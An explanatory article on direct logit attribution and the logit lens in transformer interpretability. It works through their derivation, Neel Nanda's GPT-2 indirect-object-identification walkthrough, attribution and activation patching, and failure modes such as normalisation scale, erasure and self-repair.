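# Direct logit attribution and the logit lens as first-pass interpretability tools

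## What do the logit lens and direct logit attribution measure?

Direct logit attribution (DLA) and the logit lens are two methods for studying how a language model chooses its next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which researchers try to reverse-engineer the computation a trained neural network performs. DLA splits the score the model gives a token into the contributions from each part of the model. The logit lens converts the model's internal state partway through the computation into a guess at the next token, as though the model had stopped there.

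Both methods take little compute, because they use only the internal values saved from one ordinary run of the model. In the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for the TransformerLens software library, Neel Nanda applies both to a small model before running experiments that alter the model's internal values. Whether that order makes sense depends on what the two methods measure, which follows from how a transformer, the standard design for language models, computes its scores.

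### From tokens to logits

A transformer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and embeddings with 1,600 entries. Each token position then has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its output to. The attention heads in a layer move information from earlier positions to the current one. The layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) then processes each position separately.

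*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) builds its analysis on this additive structure. At any depth, the residual stream is just the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each attention layer's output can be split further, into a sum of head outputs. Standard code stacks the results of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix, but cutting that matrix into one block per head gives each head's output separately. An MLP layer's output likewise splits into a contribution from each neuron plus a bias. A "component" can therefore be a layer, a head or a neuron, depending on the question.

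Two operations turn the final residual stream into a score, or logit, for each token. First, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Some models, including Llama 2, use a simpler variant called RMSNorm, which skips subtracting the mean and divides by the root mean square (RMS) of the entries (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The model then multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of the normalised vector with that token's column. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

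Of these steps, only the division and the softmax are non-linear. Elhage and colleagues show that centring is a fixed linear operation and that the gain and bias merge into the next matrix. The rest of layer normalisation is division by a single number that depends on the whole vector.

A component can affect the logits directly, through the residual stream to the unembedding, or indirectly, through later components that take its output as input and write something different. If a head adds the vector *a* to the residual stream and *R*(*a*) is what the rest of the network computes from it, *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) gives the logits, ignoring normalisation, as *W·a* + *W·R*(*a*), where *W* is the unembedding. The first term is the direct effect and the second is the indirect effect.

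Researchers measure the second term by intervening on the model. Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with a neutral value such as its average, to see what changes. Activation patching replaces an activation (any internal value) in one run with its value from a run on another prompt, and measures how much the output changes. Each test requires another run of the model.

### Splitting a logit

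DLA measures the direct effect alone, and it does so by algebra. Write the final residual stream at the last position as a sum of outputs, *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ, counting the embedding as one of them. Let *s* be the number by which the final normalisation divided that sum on this particular run. Let *w* be the token's unembedding direction, with the centring and the gain already merged into it, and let *b* collect the bias terms. Then

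logit = (*c*₁·*w*)/*s* + (*c*₂·*w*)/*s* + … + (*c*ₙ·*w*)/*s* + *b*

and each term (*cᵢ*·*w*)/*s* is the direct logit attribution of one component.

The derivation treats *s* as a constant. Normalising each output separately would give pieces that do not add up, because the scale is a property of the whole stream. The TransformerLens documentation page *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* gives this as the reason for reusing the scale saved from the run. Since *s* is the value the model used, the sum is exact. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) used this as a check on two open models, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, and found average gaps of 0.045 and 0.048 nats (the natural-logarithm units also used for logits) between the sum and the model's own margin. In a worked example in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the contributions exceed a margin of 4.31 logits by 0.04. Gaps of that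 size are probably due to rounding; Gao and Gao ran their models in 16-bit arithmetic. The exactness applies only to the logit's value. As *READ* (2026) notes for video models, the fixed scale gives credit even to an output that only lengthens the residual stream, although lengthening it leaves the logit unchanged.

In practice, researchers usually decompose a logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. For example, in "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", the correct continuation is "Mary" and a plausible wrong one is "John". The task of telling them apart is called indirect object identification (IOI). The formula is the same, except that *w* is now the "Mary" direction minus the "John" direction.

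One reason to subtract one token's logit from another's is that adding the same constant to every logit changes no probabilities. A component that raised every logit by 5 would receive an attribution of 5 for any single token, despite having no effect on the probabilities. Subtraction cancels this constant. The logit difference also equals the difference in log-probability between the two tokens, so a difference of *d* makes one token *e*ᵈ times as likely as the other.

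The subtraction also isolates the choice between the two names. The model must first determine that a name should come next, rather than "the" or "her", but components that raise both names equally cancel out, leaving those that distinguish Mary from John. Some unwanted preferences remain. In GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version of the model, the bias of the final normalisation alone raises "John" by about 1 logit relative to "Mary". Nanda's notebook therefore includes every sentence twice, with the roles of the two names swapped, so that this bias averages out. On its eight prompts, the final residual stream, scaled and projected in this way, gives 3.552, the same as the model's own average logit difference.

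Attributing the log-probability of the correct answer can hide the components that produce it, because log-probabilities saturate. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives an example in which a hundred components each add 1 to the correct token's logit, while the next-highest logit is 0. Removing any one component leaves the model almost certain of the answer, so the log-probability barely changes and no component seems to matter, although together they produce the entire answer. Logits do not saturate like this, but using a logit difference requires choosing a wrong answer to compare against. The TransformerLens documentation calls this choice "both important and difficult" and advises also looking at a component's effect on all tokens.

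Suppose a toy model has two dimensions and its normalization only divides by the root mean square, with no gain or bias. The answer direction (correct token minus wrong token) is (1, −1). The embedding writes (1, 2), head A writes (4, −1), and a later head B writes (−1, 1). The final residual stream is their sum, (4, 2), whose root mean square is √((16 + 4)/2) ≈ 3.162.

| Component | Output | Output · (1, −1) | Contribution (÷ 3.162) |
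|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | −1 | −0.316 |
| Head A | (4, −1) | 5 | 1.581 |
| Head B | (−1, 1) | −2 | −0.632 |
| Total | (4, 2) | 2 | 0.632 |

The correct token is about 1.9 times as likely as the wrong one. Head A's direct effect produces this preference, and head B's reduces it. The table would be the same whether head B writes (−1, 1) on every prompt or only in response to what head A wrote. In the second case, B's −0.632 is an indirect effect of A, but DLA attributes it to B. Gao and Gao describe the general rule that direct accounting attributes each nat to the last component that wrote it, while their patching experiments attribute it to its source.

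Attribution can also be finer or coarser than a single head. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so Ferrando and colleagues can divide its attribution further by source position. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) instead groups all the heads in each layer to study instructions that forbid a model to use a target word. Near the end of the network, the attention layers' contributions to the forbidden word's logit turn negative. Every late MLP layer raises that logit, whether or not the model obeys.

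### The logit lens as a running total

The logit lens takes the residual stream at an earlier layer and passes it through the final normalisation and the unembedding, skipping everything in between. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts, describes direct logit attribution (DLA) as an extension of the lens to single components. The toy model shows that the two methods are closely related but can differ, because there are two ways to handle the scale.

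| State after | Residual stream | Reading with the final scale (3.162) | Scale of this state | Reading with that scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | −0.316 | 1.581 | −0.632 |
| Head A | (5, 1) | 1.265 | 3.606 | 1.109 |
| Head B | (4, 2) | 0.632 | 3.162 | 0.632 |

If the final scale is reused, the lens readings are the running total of the DLA contributions: −0.316, then −0.316 + 1.581 = 1.265, then 0.632. The difference between consecutive readings equals the contribution of the component between them. Nanda's notebook computes its lens this way and uses the differences to get each layer's attribution.

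Normalising each middle state afresh breaks the identity. After head A the reading is 1.109 instead of 1.265, and the step up from the embedding is 1.742, which exceeds head A's attribution of 1.581 because the scale changes between the two states. The lens is nevertheless usually computed this way. Nanda's glossary correctly equates this form with zero-ablating all the later layers (setting their outputs to zero), so it shows what the model would predict without those outputs. The version with the final scale measures how much of the final logit difference is already present at that point.

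The choice of scale often doesn't affect which token ranks first. Dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their order, so both versions rank the vocabulary identically in a model with RMSNorm and no biases. In GPT-2 the rankings can differ, because the final normalisation adds its bias after the division, and the bias's relative weight therefore depends on the scale. The two versions give different probabilities in both kinds of model.

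The readings need not improve from layer to layer. In an example from the TransformerLens documentation, a tiny model trained on children's stories is given the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". The word "road" starts at rank 4,442, rises to 78 by the input of the seventh layer, falls back to 387 one layer later and finishes at 6.

### The 2020 observation

The logit lens comes from the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The post applied it to the 48-layer GPT-2, using part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input. One set of plots showed the top prediction at every second layer for each token. Another showed how each layer ranked the model's final prediction. A third used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to compare each layer's distribution with the final layer's.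 For all of these plots, nostalgebraist recomputed the normalisation for each intermediate state.

Across the layers, the guesses tended to go from nonsense to shallow guesses of roughly the right part of speech or register, and then to better ones, though some phases were sometimes missing. After "GPT-3, an aut", the guess at an earlier layer was "oreceptor", and the final guess was the correct "oregressive". After "175", the guess was first "million" and finally a comma, but the text had "billion". The final guess usually ranked high by the middle of the network, and the later layers refined the ranking.

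The logit lens relies on intermediate layers using roughly the same coordinates as the final layer. A network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, and the lens would return gibberish throughout even though no information was lost. nostalgebraist offered two reasons why trained transformers don't behave like that. First, each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, so keeping a vector in the same coordinates is easier to learn than rotating it. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes across the layers rather than a few big ones.

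Nostalgebraist was not fully satisfied with this explanation. It predicts a gradual change from states that look like the input to states that look like the output, but the plots showed the input vanishing after a single layer. Readers pointed out that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is not a true distance, and when nostalgebraist measured from the input instead, the jump was much smaller. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. John Hewitt's *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes a more basic objection: the stream is a sum, but each later term depends non-linearly on the earlier ones, so the architecture doesn't guarantee that applying the final matrix to a middle state shows what the model will predict. This seems right, and it means the lens has to be tested on each model. On some models it gives implausible predictions.

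nostalgebraist's own caveat was that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it", and one example in the post bears this out. The first sentence of the prompt was about people who use the word "plasma" for a state of matter. The second began "Other times, when people say", repeating three words of the first, and the model correctly continued with "plasma". Read through the lens at the last position, the word ranked poorly until the very last layers. Yet the model must have been carrying it somewhere, in enough detail to copy it. At the position where "plasma" first occurred, the later layers preserved the word strikingly well, and nostalgebraist guessed that early layers keep rare tokens available for later ones to fetch.

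## What does a first pass look like, and why do it before activation patching?

Nanda's TransformerLens notebook is a worked example of a first pass. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 small performs the IOI task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), whose published abstract gives a circuit of 28 attention heads in seven classes. Nanda gives up rigour for speed and tries to recover the outline of that circuit with generic tools. Because Nanda knew the answer beforehand, the notebook demonstrates the method but is only weak evidence of how it would do on an unsolved problem.

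### From 144 heads to a handful

Nanda first checks that the model can do the task. On a test sentence about John giving a bottle of milk to Mary, with the last word left off, the model assigns "Mary" a probability of 70% and "John" 4.5%. The eight prompts for the analysis come from four sentence frames, each in two versions. Every name is a single token and every prompt is 15 tokens long, including a marker at the start, so each position has the same role in every prompt.

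The average logit difference is 3.55, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The difference varies a lot between prompts. In the frame with Dan and Sid, it is 1.72 when the answer is "Dan" and 5.28 when the answer is "Sid", so a researcher who looked at only one of the two would misjudge how well the model does the task.

Before measuring anything inside the model, Nanda sketches two ways it might work. The model could collect both names at the last token and then delete the repeated one, which seems suited to an MLP layer. In that case, MLP layers should directly contribute most of the logit difference. Or a signal about the repetition could keep an attention head from attending to "John", so that it copies only "Mary". Attention heads should then make most of the direct contribution.

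Nanda first applies the logit lens to the residual stream at the last token, taking readings at 25 points: the start of each of the twelve layers (numbered 0 to 11), the point between each layer's attention and MLP parts, and the end of the network. The readings do not distinguish the names until layer 7. The attention part of layer 9 then adds nearly all of the final logit difference, and the readings fall after that.

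Attributing the logit difference to whole layers shows the same thing. Attention layer 9 increases the difference a lot, attention layers 10 and 11 reduce it, and the MLP layers hardly matter. This counts against the idea that an MLP deletes "John". Nanda finds the result unsurprising because the task is mostly about moving a name from one place to another, which is what attention does.

Splitting the attention layers gives 144 heads, and only a few have large attributions. L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9) contributes 2.99 logits, and L9H6 is also strongly positive. L10H7 and L11H10 have negative attributions. L10H7 contributes roughly −1.9 logits, which multiplies the odds of the wrong name over the right one by about seven. Nanda had not expected such heads, though the original study had found them too.

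The last step of the first pass is to look at where these heads attend. Nanda plots the three most positive and three most negative heads on the first prompt, and both kinds attend from the last token to "Mary". This suggests that they copy the name they attend to, and that the negative heads write it with the opposite sign. Attention patterns can't confirm this, because they show which position a head reads from but not what information it takes from there. By the later layers, the vector at a name's position may contain much besides the name.

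All of this takes one run of the model on the eight prompts. It doesn't explain how these heads come to attend to "Mary" instead of "John", which is the most interesting question.

### What patching adds

For activation patching, Nanda pairs each prompt with a corrupted version that changes only the second mention of the subject. "John gave the bag to" becomes "Mary gave the bag to", and the right answer flips. Measured against the original answers, the average logit difference on the corrupted prompts is −3.55. Nanda then patches activations from the original, clean run into the corrupted run one at a time and scores each result:

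score = (patched difference + 3.55) / 7.10

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original answer. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching* (2023), points out that setting all the logits to zero would score 0.5 on this task, because the logit difference would then be 0, halfway between −3.55 and 3.55. A patch that merely breaks the model can therefore look like a partial success.

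The first sweep patches the residual stream at each layer and position. In the early layers, restoring the vector at the second mention of the subject recovers almost the whole logit difference, and restoring any other position does essentially nothing. During layers 7 and 8 the effect moves to the last token, where it stays. The start and end positions follow from the setup, because the prompts differ only at the second mention and the model predicts the answer from the last token. The new findings are that the information passes through no other token on the way and that it moves within about two layers.

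DLA could not have shown this, because it decomposes the residual stream at the last token, and a head that writes to the second "John" adds nothing to that sum. The lens readings miss it for the same reason. They show no ability before layer 7, even though the information that determines the answer is in the network from the start, at another position. The heads in layers 7 and 8 do write to the last token, but their main effect is on where later heads attend, so it counts as indirect.

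Nanda next patches the outputs of whole layers. Attention layers 7 and 8 now matter a great deal, as does layer 9. Only the first MLP layer has a large effect, and Nanda doubts that this effect has much to do with the task. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer seems to act as an extension of the embedding, so it matters wherever the input token has changed.

Patching each head's output then identifies L3H0, L5H5 and L6H9 in the earlier layers, and L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 in the middle. DLA had identified none of these six. To find out what each group does, Nanda separately patches a head's attention pattern, which determines where it reads from, and its values, which are the information it moves. The early and late heads matter because of their patterns, and the middle heads because of their values.

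These results fit an account in which the early heads detect that "John" is a repeat, the middle heads carry that information from the second "John" to the last token, and the late heads use it to attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy that name to the output. The attention patterns mostly agree, except that two of the three early heads attend to the word after the first "John" instead of to "John" itself. These two are induction heads, which normally continue repeated sequences by finding an earlier copy of the current token and attending to what followed it. Nanda guesses that the model reused them because they respond only when a token has occurred before.

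The three groups match the broad outline of the published circuit, though Nanda missed many of its lesser heads.

### What each step costs

The loops in the notebook give an exact count of runs. Each run processes all eight prompts together.

| Step | What it covers | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens and DLA | 25 lens readings, every layer, all 144 heads | 1 |
| Patching the residual stream | 12 layers × 15 positions | 180 |
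| Patching attention and MLP outputs | 2 × 12 layers × 15 positions | 360 |
| Patching head outputs | 144 heads, all positions together | 144 |
| Patching head values and patterns | 2 × 144 heads | 288 |

The patching takes 972 runs, plus one on the corrupted prompts to get the baseline. That is manageable on a model as small as GPT-2 small, and Nanda makes the same point about small models and coarse patches. Compute becomes an obstacle with larger models, or when a researcher wants to patch every head at every position or patch single neurons.

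Attribution patching, which Nanda developed with colleagues at Anthropic, estimates the results of patches without running them. It treats the model as roughly linear around the corrupted run. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust a network, gives the gradient of the logit difference with respect to every activation, meaning how fast the difference changes as that activation changes. The estimated effect of a patch is then

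(clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

and two forward runs and one backward pass are enough for every possible patch. DLA also takes a dot product, but with the fixed direction that separates the two answers in the unembedding. The gradient takes in the routes through later layers as well, so attribution patching can pick up the indirect effects that DLA leaves out.

Nanda estimates that attribution patching takes 30,000 times less computation than activation patching on GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The model has 1,200 heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. Attribution patching takes about as much computation as four runs, because a backward pass takes roughly twice as much as a forward one. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would first patch each head across all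 positions, then test individual positions only for the heads that mattered. That first step takes 1,200 runs, which is 300 times the computation of attribution patching.

The estimates are less accurate than real patches. On the IOI task they match real patches well for head outputs and for the attention patterns and values inside heads. They are poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer, where a patch changes too much at once for a linear approximation to hold. Nanda therefore recommends using the method to find candidates, which the researcher should then test with real patches. A missed component does more harm than a false positive, because the later patching will catch only the false positive.

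### Why begin at the output?

Nanda starts with DLA mainly because the output is the easiest part of a model to understand. Training optimises it directly, and each of its values corresponds to a word. A vector in the middle of the network is harder to interpret. Someone who knows which heads write "Mary" into the output can work backwards to find what determines those heads' behaviour.

Speed is another reason. Nanda built TransformerLens to minimize the time between having an idea and seeing a result, so that researchers can try many ideas and drop the bad ones. Once the activations from one run are in memory, each new way of dividing up the logit difference takes almost no time. DLA also needs no corrupted prompt, whereas patching results depend heavily on which corrupted prompt is used. In the notebook's design, for example, the positions of the first two names never change, so patching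 cannot distinguish heads that track which name is the answer from heads that track its position.

DLA also produces a short list of heads to investigate, though the notebook gives only limited support for this reason to run it first. Nanda's patching sweeps cover all 144 heads regardless, so the list saves no runs. Patching only the heads with large attributions would have missed the early and middle heads, and so most of the explanation. The list is more useful for making specific predictions. For instance, Nanda predicts that patching L9H9 at the last token will have a large effect, and the sweep confirms it. Even for heads on the list, the size of the attribution is a poor guide to the effect of removing them. Subtracting L9H9's attribution from the average logit difference would give 0.57, but ablating the head lowers the difference only to 2.92, because later heads compensate.

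Activation patching can generate hypotheses as well as confirm those suggested by DLA. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes exploratory patching from confirmatory patching. In exploratory patching, a researcher patches components one at a time, usually in a sweep, to see which are involved. In confirmatory patching, the researcher already has a proposed circuit and patches many components at once to check that it is complete, for example by corrupting everything outside the circuit, over a wide range of prompts, and seeing whether the model still gives the right answer.

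By this standard Nanda's whole notebook is exploratory, including its 972 patched runs. Nanda doesn't test whether the three groups of heads are sufficient for the task. The patches are better causal evidence than DLA for the individual heads, but they can also miss components. Nanda copies clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether an activation is enough to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show that if two components are both needed, restoring only one achieves nothing, so the sweep will overlook both. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run would find them, but would overlook two components that can each do the job alone.

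Heimersheim and Nanda's rule of thumb for patching is to start with the residual stream and then move to finer components. The last stage is path patching, in which the change in one component reaches only one chosen target. Direct logit attribution fits naturally before this sequence. It uses the same metric, the logit difference, which they trust most when metrics disagree.

### How the advice to beginners changed

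ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering, based its IOI exercises on Nanda's notebook and added more by replicating the original study. It wanted to give students a sense of exploratory analysis of a transformer. *The IOI circuit & activation patching*, a third-party study guide, lists the exercises in the notebook's order: task setup, logit attribution, then activation patching. Path patching and a full replication of the circuit follow as optional extensions.

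The course's developer chose the simplest case for the first path-patching exercise, in which students patch the path from one component directly to the final residual stream. This measures a direct effect by intervention, so students who do all the exercises first calculate the quantity behind DLA algebraically and later measure it experimentally. Many may not do them all, since an assignment on the same site as the study guide requires students to do an activation patch but lets them skim the logit attribution code and skip its exercises.

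Nanda's recommendations have moved in a similar direction. In late 2022, Nanda advised newcomers studying toy language models of one to four layers to start with two main tools, DLA and activation patching. According to this advice, DLA finds the end of a circuit and works best in late layers, while patching works anywhere. DLA was especially useful in models without MLP layers, because the heads in the last layer can only affect the output.

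By September 2025, Nanda's list of techniques that beginners must know contained activation patching, linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations), sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into more interpretable parts) and studying the texts that most strongly activate a given part of a model. DLA had moved to a second list of nice-to-have techniques, where he mentioned the logit lens as a simpler version of it. The only other entry was steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour.

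Nanda gives no reason for ranking DLA below patching. The list of essentials is short because Nanda thinks beginners should spend at most a month on the basics and learn the rest by doing research. Nanda had also come to see the larger project that the IOI work belonged to, completely reverse-engineering a model, as "basically doomed", and wanted more work on the high-level behaviour of models. Reasoning models added to the difficulty because they write thousands of tokens before answering, while most interpretability techniques study the computation of a single token. But that limitation applies to activation patching as much as to DLA, so it can't explain why patching is essential and DLA is optional.

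The 2025 ranking also concerns what to learn first, not what to run first. For exploring a new problem, Nanda still favours quick measurements. He advises producing a new plot every few minutes where possible, and changing approach after two hours without learning anything.

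## When does direct logit attribution mislead?

DLA divides up the logits of one run exactly, so any error lies in what researchers infer from the result. If a head has an attribution of 2, the logit would not necessarily fall by 2 without it, and the head does not necessarily matter more than one with an attribution of 0.

### Removing a component changes the scale

In the toy model, head B has an attribution of −0.632, so DLA implies that removing it would raise the logit difference from 0.632 to 1.265. The logit difference rises only to 1.109, because removing head B makes the residual stream vector longer, so the normalisation divides by 3.606 instead of 3.162.

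The same reasoning gives the size of the error for any component. If removing it changes the scale from *s* to *s*′, the remaining logit is DLA's prediction multiplied by *s*/*s*′. In the toy model this ratio is 0.877.

Nanda argues that the linear approximations in attribution patching work when a change affects only a small part of the residual stream, as a single head usually does. The same argument applies to DLA, and Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested how well it holds there in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. To measure the true direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 small, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, normalised the result afresh and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. Over 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, the average gap between DLA and the true direct effect was 49% of the average size of that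 effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). They also fine-tuned a version of the model in which a constant replaces the standard deviation in every normalisation. The gap was zero in this version and 58% in a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept ordinary normalisation.

The 49% figure is for a single token's logit, and it probably overstates the error for the main heads in a logit difference. A 2% change in scale shifts a logit of 15 by 0.3, which is larger than the entire contribution of a head that adds 0.2. The same change shifts the IOI logit difference of 3.55 by only about 0.07, which is small compared with L9H9's attribution of 2.99.

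Fixing the scale can also hide a component's effect altogether. Some neurons in the last MLP layer have large output weights but raise or lower all logits almost equally, so they contribute almost nothing to any logit difference. They affect the output by changing the scale, which makes the whole distribution sharper or flatter. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 medium with their averages, the model's predictions got worse, but the same change had no effect in the version without normalisation.

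To catch these errors, a researcher can repeat Baroni and colleagues' subtraction for the components of interest. The subtraction requires only the final normalisation and unembedding, not another run of the model.

### Components that act through other components

A head can be necessary for the right answer and still have a direct logit attribution (DLA) near zero. For example, DLA missed the early heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit because they write at the second "John" and not at the last token.

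*Interpretability in the Wild* used path patching to trace how such heads influence the "name movers", the late heads that copy "Mary" to the output. Four middle heads, in layers 7 and 8, change the name movers' queries, which determine where they attend. When the researchers corrupted the input from these four heads, the name movers attended more to "John".

The early heads mainly pass on a position, which also helps explain why DLA misses them, since a position need not resemble the unembedding direction of any word. In patching experiments, replacing the early heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the first "John" seemed to be elsewhere had at least 88% of the effect of patching the four middle heads. The figure was less than 8% when the replacement outputs came from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position.

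A low attribution is therefore no reason to discard a component, especially an early one. Activation patching shows whether the component matters, and path patching shows which later components it acts through.

Another approach is to add the indirect effects to the attribution. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang et al., 2026) does this for sparse autoencoder features, each of which is a direction in the residual stream. A common way to interpret such a feature is to multiply its direction by the unembedding and list the highest-scoring tokens, but this captures only the direct effect. Query Lens first multiplies the direction by a factor (*I* + *J*) for each later attention or MLP block. *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves the direction unchanged, and *J* is the block's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the block's output responds to small changes in its input. Multiplying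 out the factors gives one term for the direct effect and one for each route through later blocks.

To test the method, Lee and colleagues artificially activated each feature on 100 neutral sentence openings and found the 25 tokens whose ranks rose most. They then counted how many of these were among the 25 tokens each method had listed.

| Model | Direct effect only | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6% | 15.2% |
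| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% |

The relative gain was larger for features further from the output, where more blocks can respond. But even Query Lens missed at least about 85% of the tokens. Derivatives describe small changes, but artificially activating a feature can be a large change, so the method does not replace an intervention.

### Erasure

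A later component can also delete what an earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2021 that transformers do this to free up space, because their neurons and heads produce far more values than the residual stream has dimensions. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023), Janiak, Rager and colleagues found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model that Nanda trained on web text and Python code.

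The projection ratio, **a**·**b**/‖**b**‖², measures how much of a head's output **b** remains in a later state **a**. A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means nothing is left in its direction. For L0H2, a head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention part of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 write in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they remove a median of 90.7% of its output.

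Janiak and colleagues tested whether these six heads were responding to L0H2. They subtracted L0H2's output from the layer 2 heads' value input and left the attention patterns unchanged. The projection ratio after layer 2 attention then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure is a response to L0H2.

DLA scores the writing and the erasing separately. Janiak and colleagues measured attribution to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 random samples of training text. L0H2's attribution had a correlation of −0.70 with the attribution of the part of the six erasing heads' output that depended on L0H2. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. The correlation was only −0.16 in an earlier version of the analysis that used these heads' whole output, because they also have other functions. The connection between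 the two sets of scores would therefore be hard to see in an ordinary DLA plot.

Janiak and colleagues then looked for words whose unembedding directions align with L0H2's usual output, and wrote four prompts that these words would naturally continue.

| Prompt | Top prediction | Second prediction | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
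| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
| The start of a method definition in a Python class | double underscore | get | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

L0H2 has a substantial attribution on all four prompts. When the researchers fed it the input from 300 unrelated texts, its attribution did not change, whereas those of four other high-scoring heads changed greatly. L0H2 favours "bottom" over "top" whatever the text is about, so its score is no evidence that it helped to work out the answer. Later heads also remove most of this preference before it reaches the output, which is another reason to discount the score. The test alone does not demonstrate this erasure, since any head with a constant output would give the same result.

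Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model and caution that the result may not generalise. They recommend combining DLA with activation patching and testing prompts that have different correct answers, so that a constant preference averages out. Nanda's IOI prompts already vary the correct answer by swapping the names. If an erased contribution varies with the answer, averaging would not remove it, but the projection ratio can detect it.

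More recent evidence suggests that partial erasure is common in larger models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared layer outputs over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions) was about −0.2. If both outputs are equally long, the later layer removes about a fifth of what the earlier one wrote, far less than in GELU-4L. Changing the strength of the earlier layer's contribution also changed the size of the correction.

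GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so a first pass on GPT-2 small may make DLA look more reliable than it is on newer models. The size of the difference is unclear because Patrawala and colleagues compared whole outputs, not their effects on particular logits. Summing the attributions of neighbouring layers would show how much they cancel for a given pair of answers.

### Self-repair

Erasure also makes DLA scores differ from the measured effects of ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component that adds *x* to a logit and a later one that subtracts 0.7*x* in response. DLA gives the earlier component a score of *x*. Ablating that component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

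Researchers first noticed heads compensating for ablated ones in the IOI task. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that ablating all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, although one of them, L9H9, has an attribution of 2.99 by itself. Other heads, which the study named backup name movers, had taken over the copying. The study tentatively attributed this to dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so might teach it to cope with missing parts.

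McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They measured each layer's importance by DLA and by ablation on factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. Ablation had the smaller effect for most prompts and layers, although they had expected it to have the larger one because it also disrupts later layers. The two measures correlated poorly except in late layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more and later MLP layers to subtract less.

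Rushing and Nanda extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They found that self-repair is usually partial and varies greatly from token to token. On some tokens it overcompensates, so ablating a helpful head raises the correct token's logit.

Part of the compensation comes from layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and ablating it makes *s*/*s*′ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by

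0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

and more than half of the expected drop of 0.5 has disappeared without any later head or MLP layer responding. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard this as a rough indication. Some of the remaining compensation comes from small sets of neurons that stop erasing the head's output once it is gone, and these neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

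The layer corrections in newer models may have a similar effect, since ablating part of one layer's output should weaken the next layer's correction of it. But Patrawala and colleagues distinguish the two phenomena because the layer corrections also occur in ordinary runs.

DLA and ablation can disagree without either being wrong, because DLA measures a head's direct contribution to the logits in the intact model, while ablation measures how well the model performs without that head. Rushing and Nanda doubt that a head has a single "true effect" when other components fully compensate for its removal. They consider partial self-repair a limited problem for finding circuits, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate of their importance rarely hides them. Components of borderline importance are more likely to be missed.

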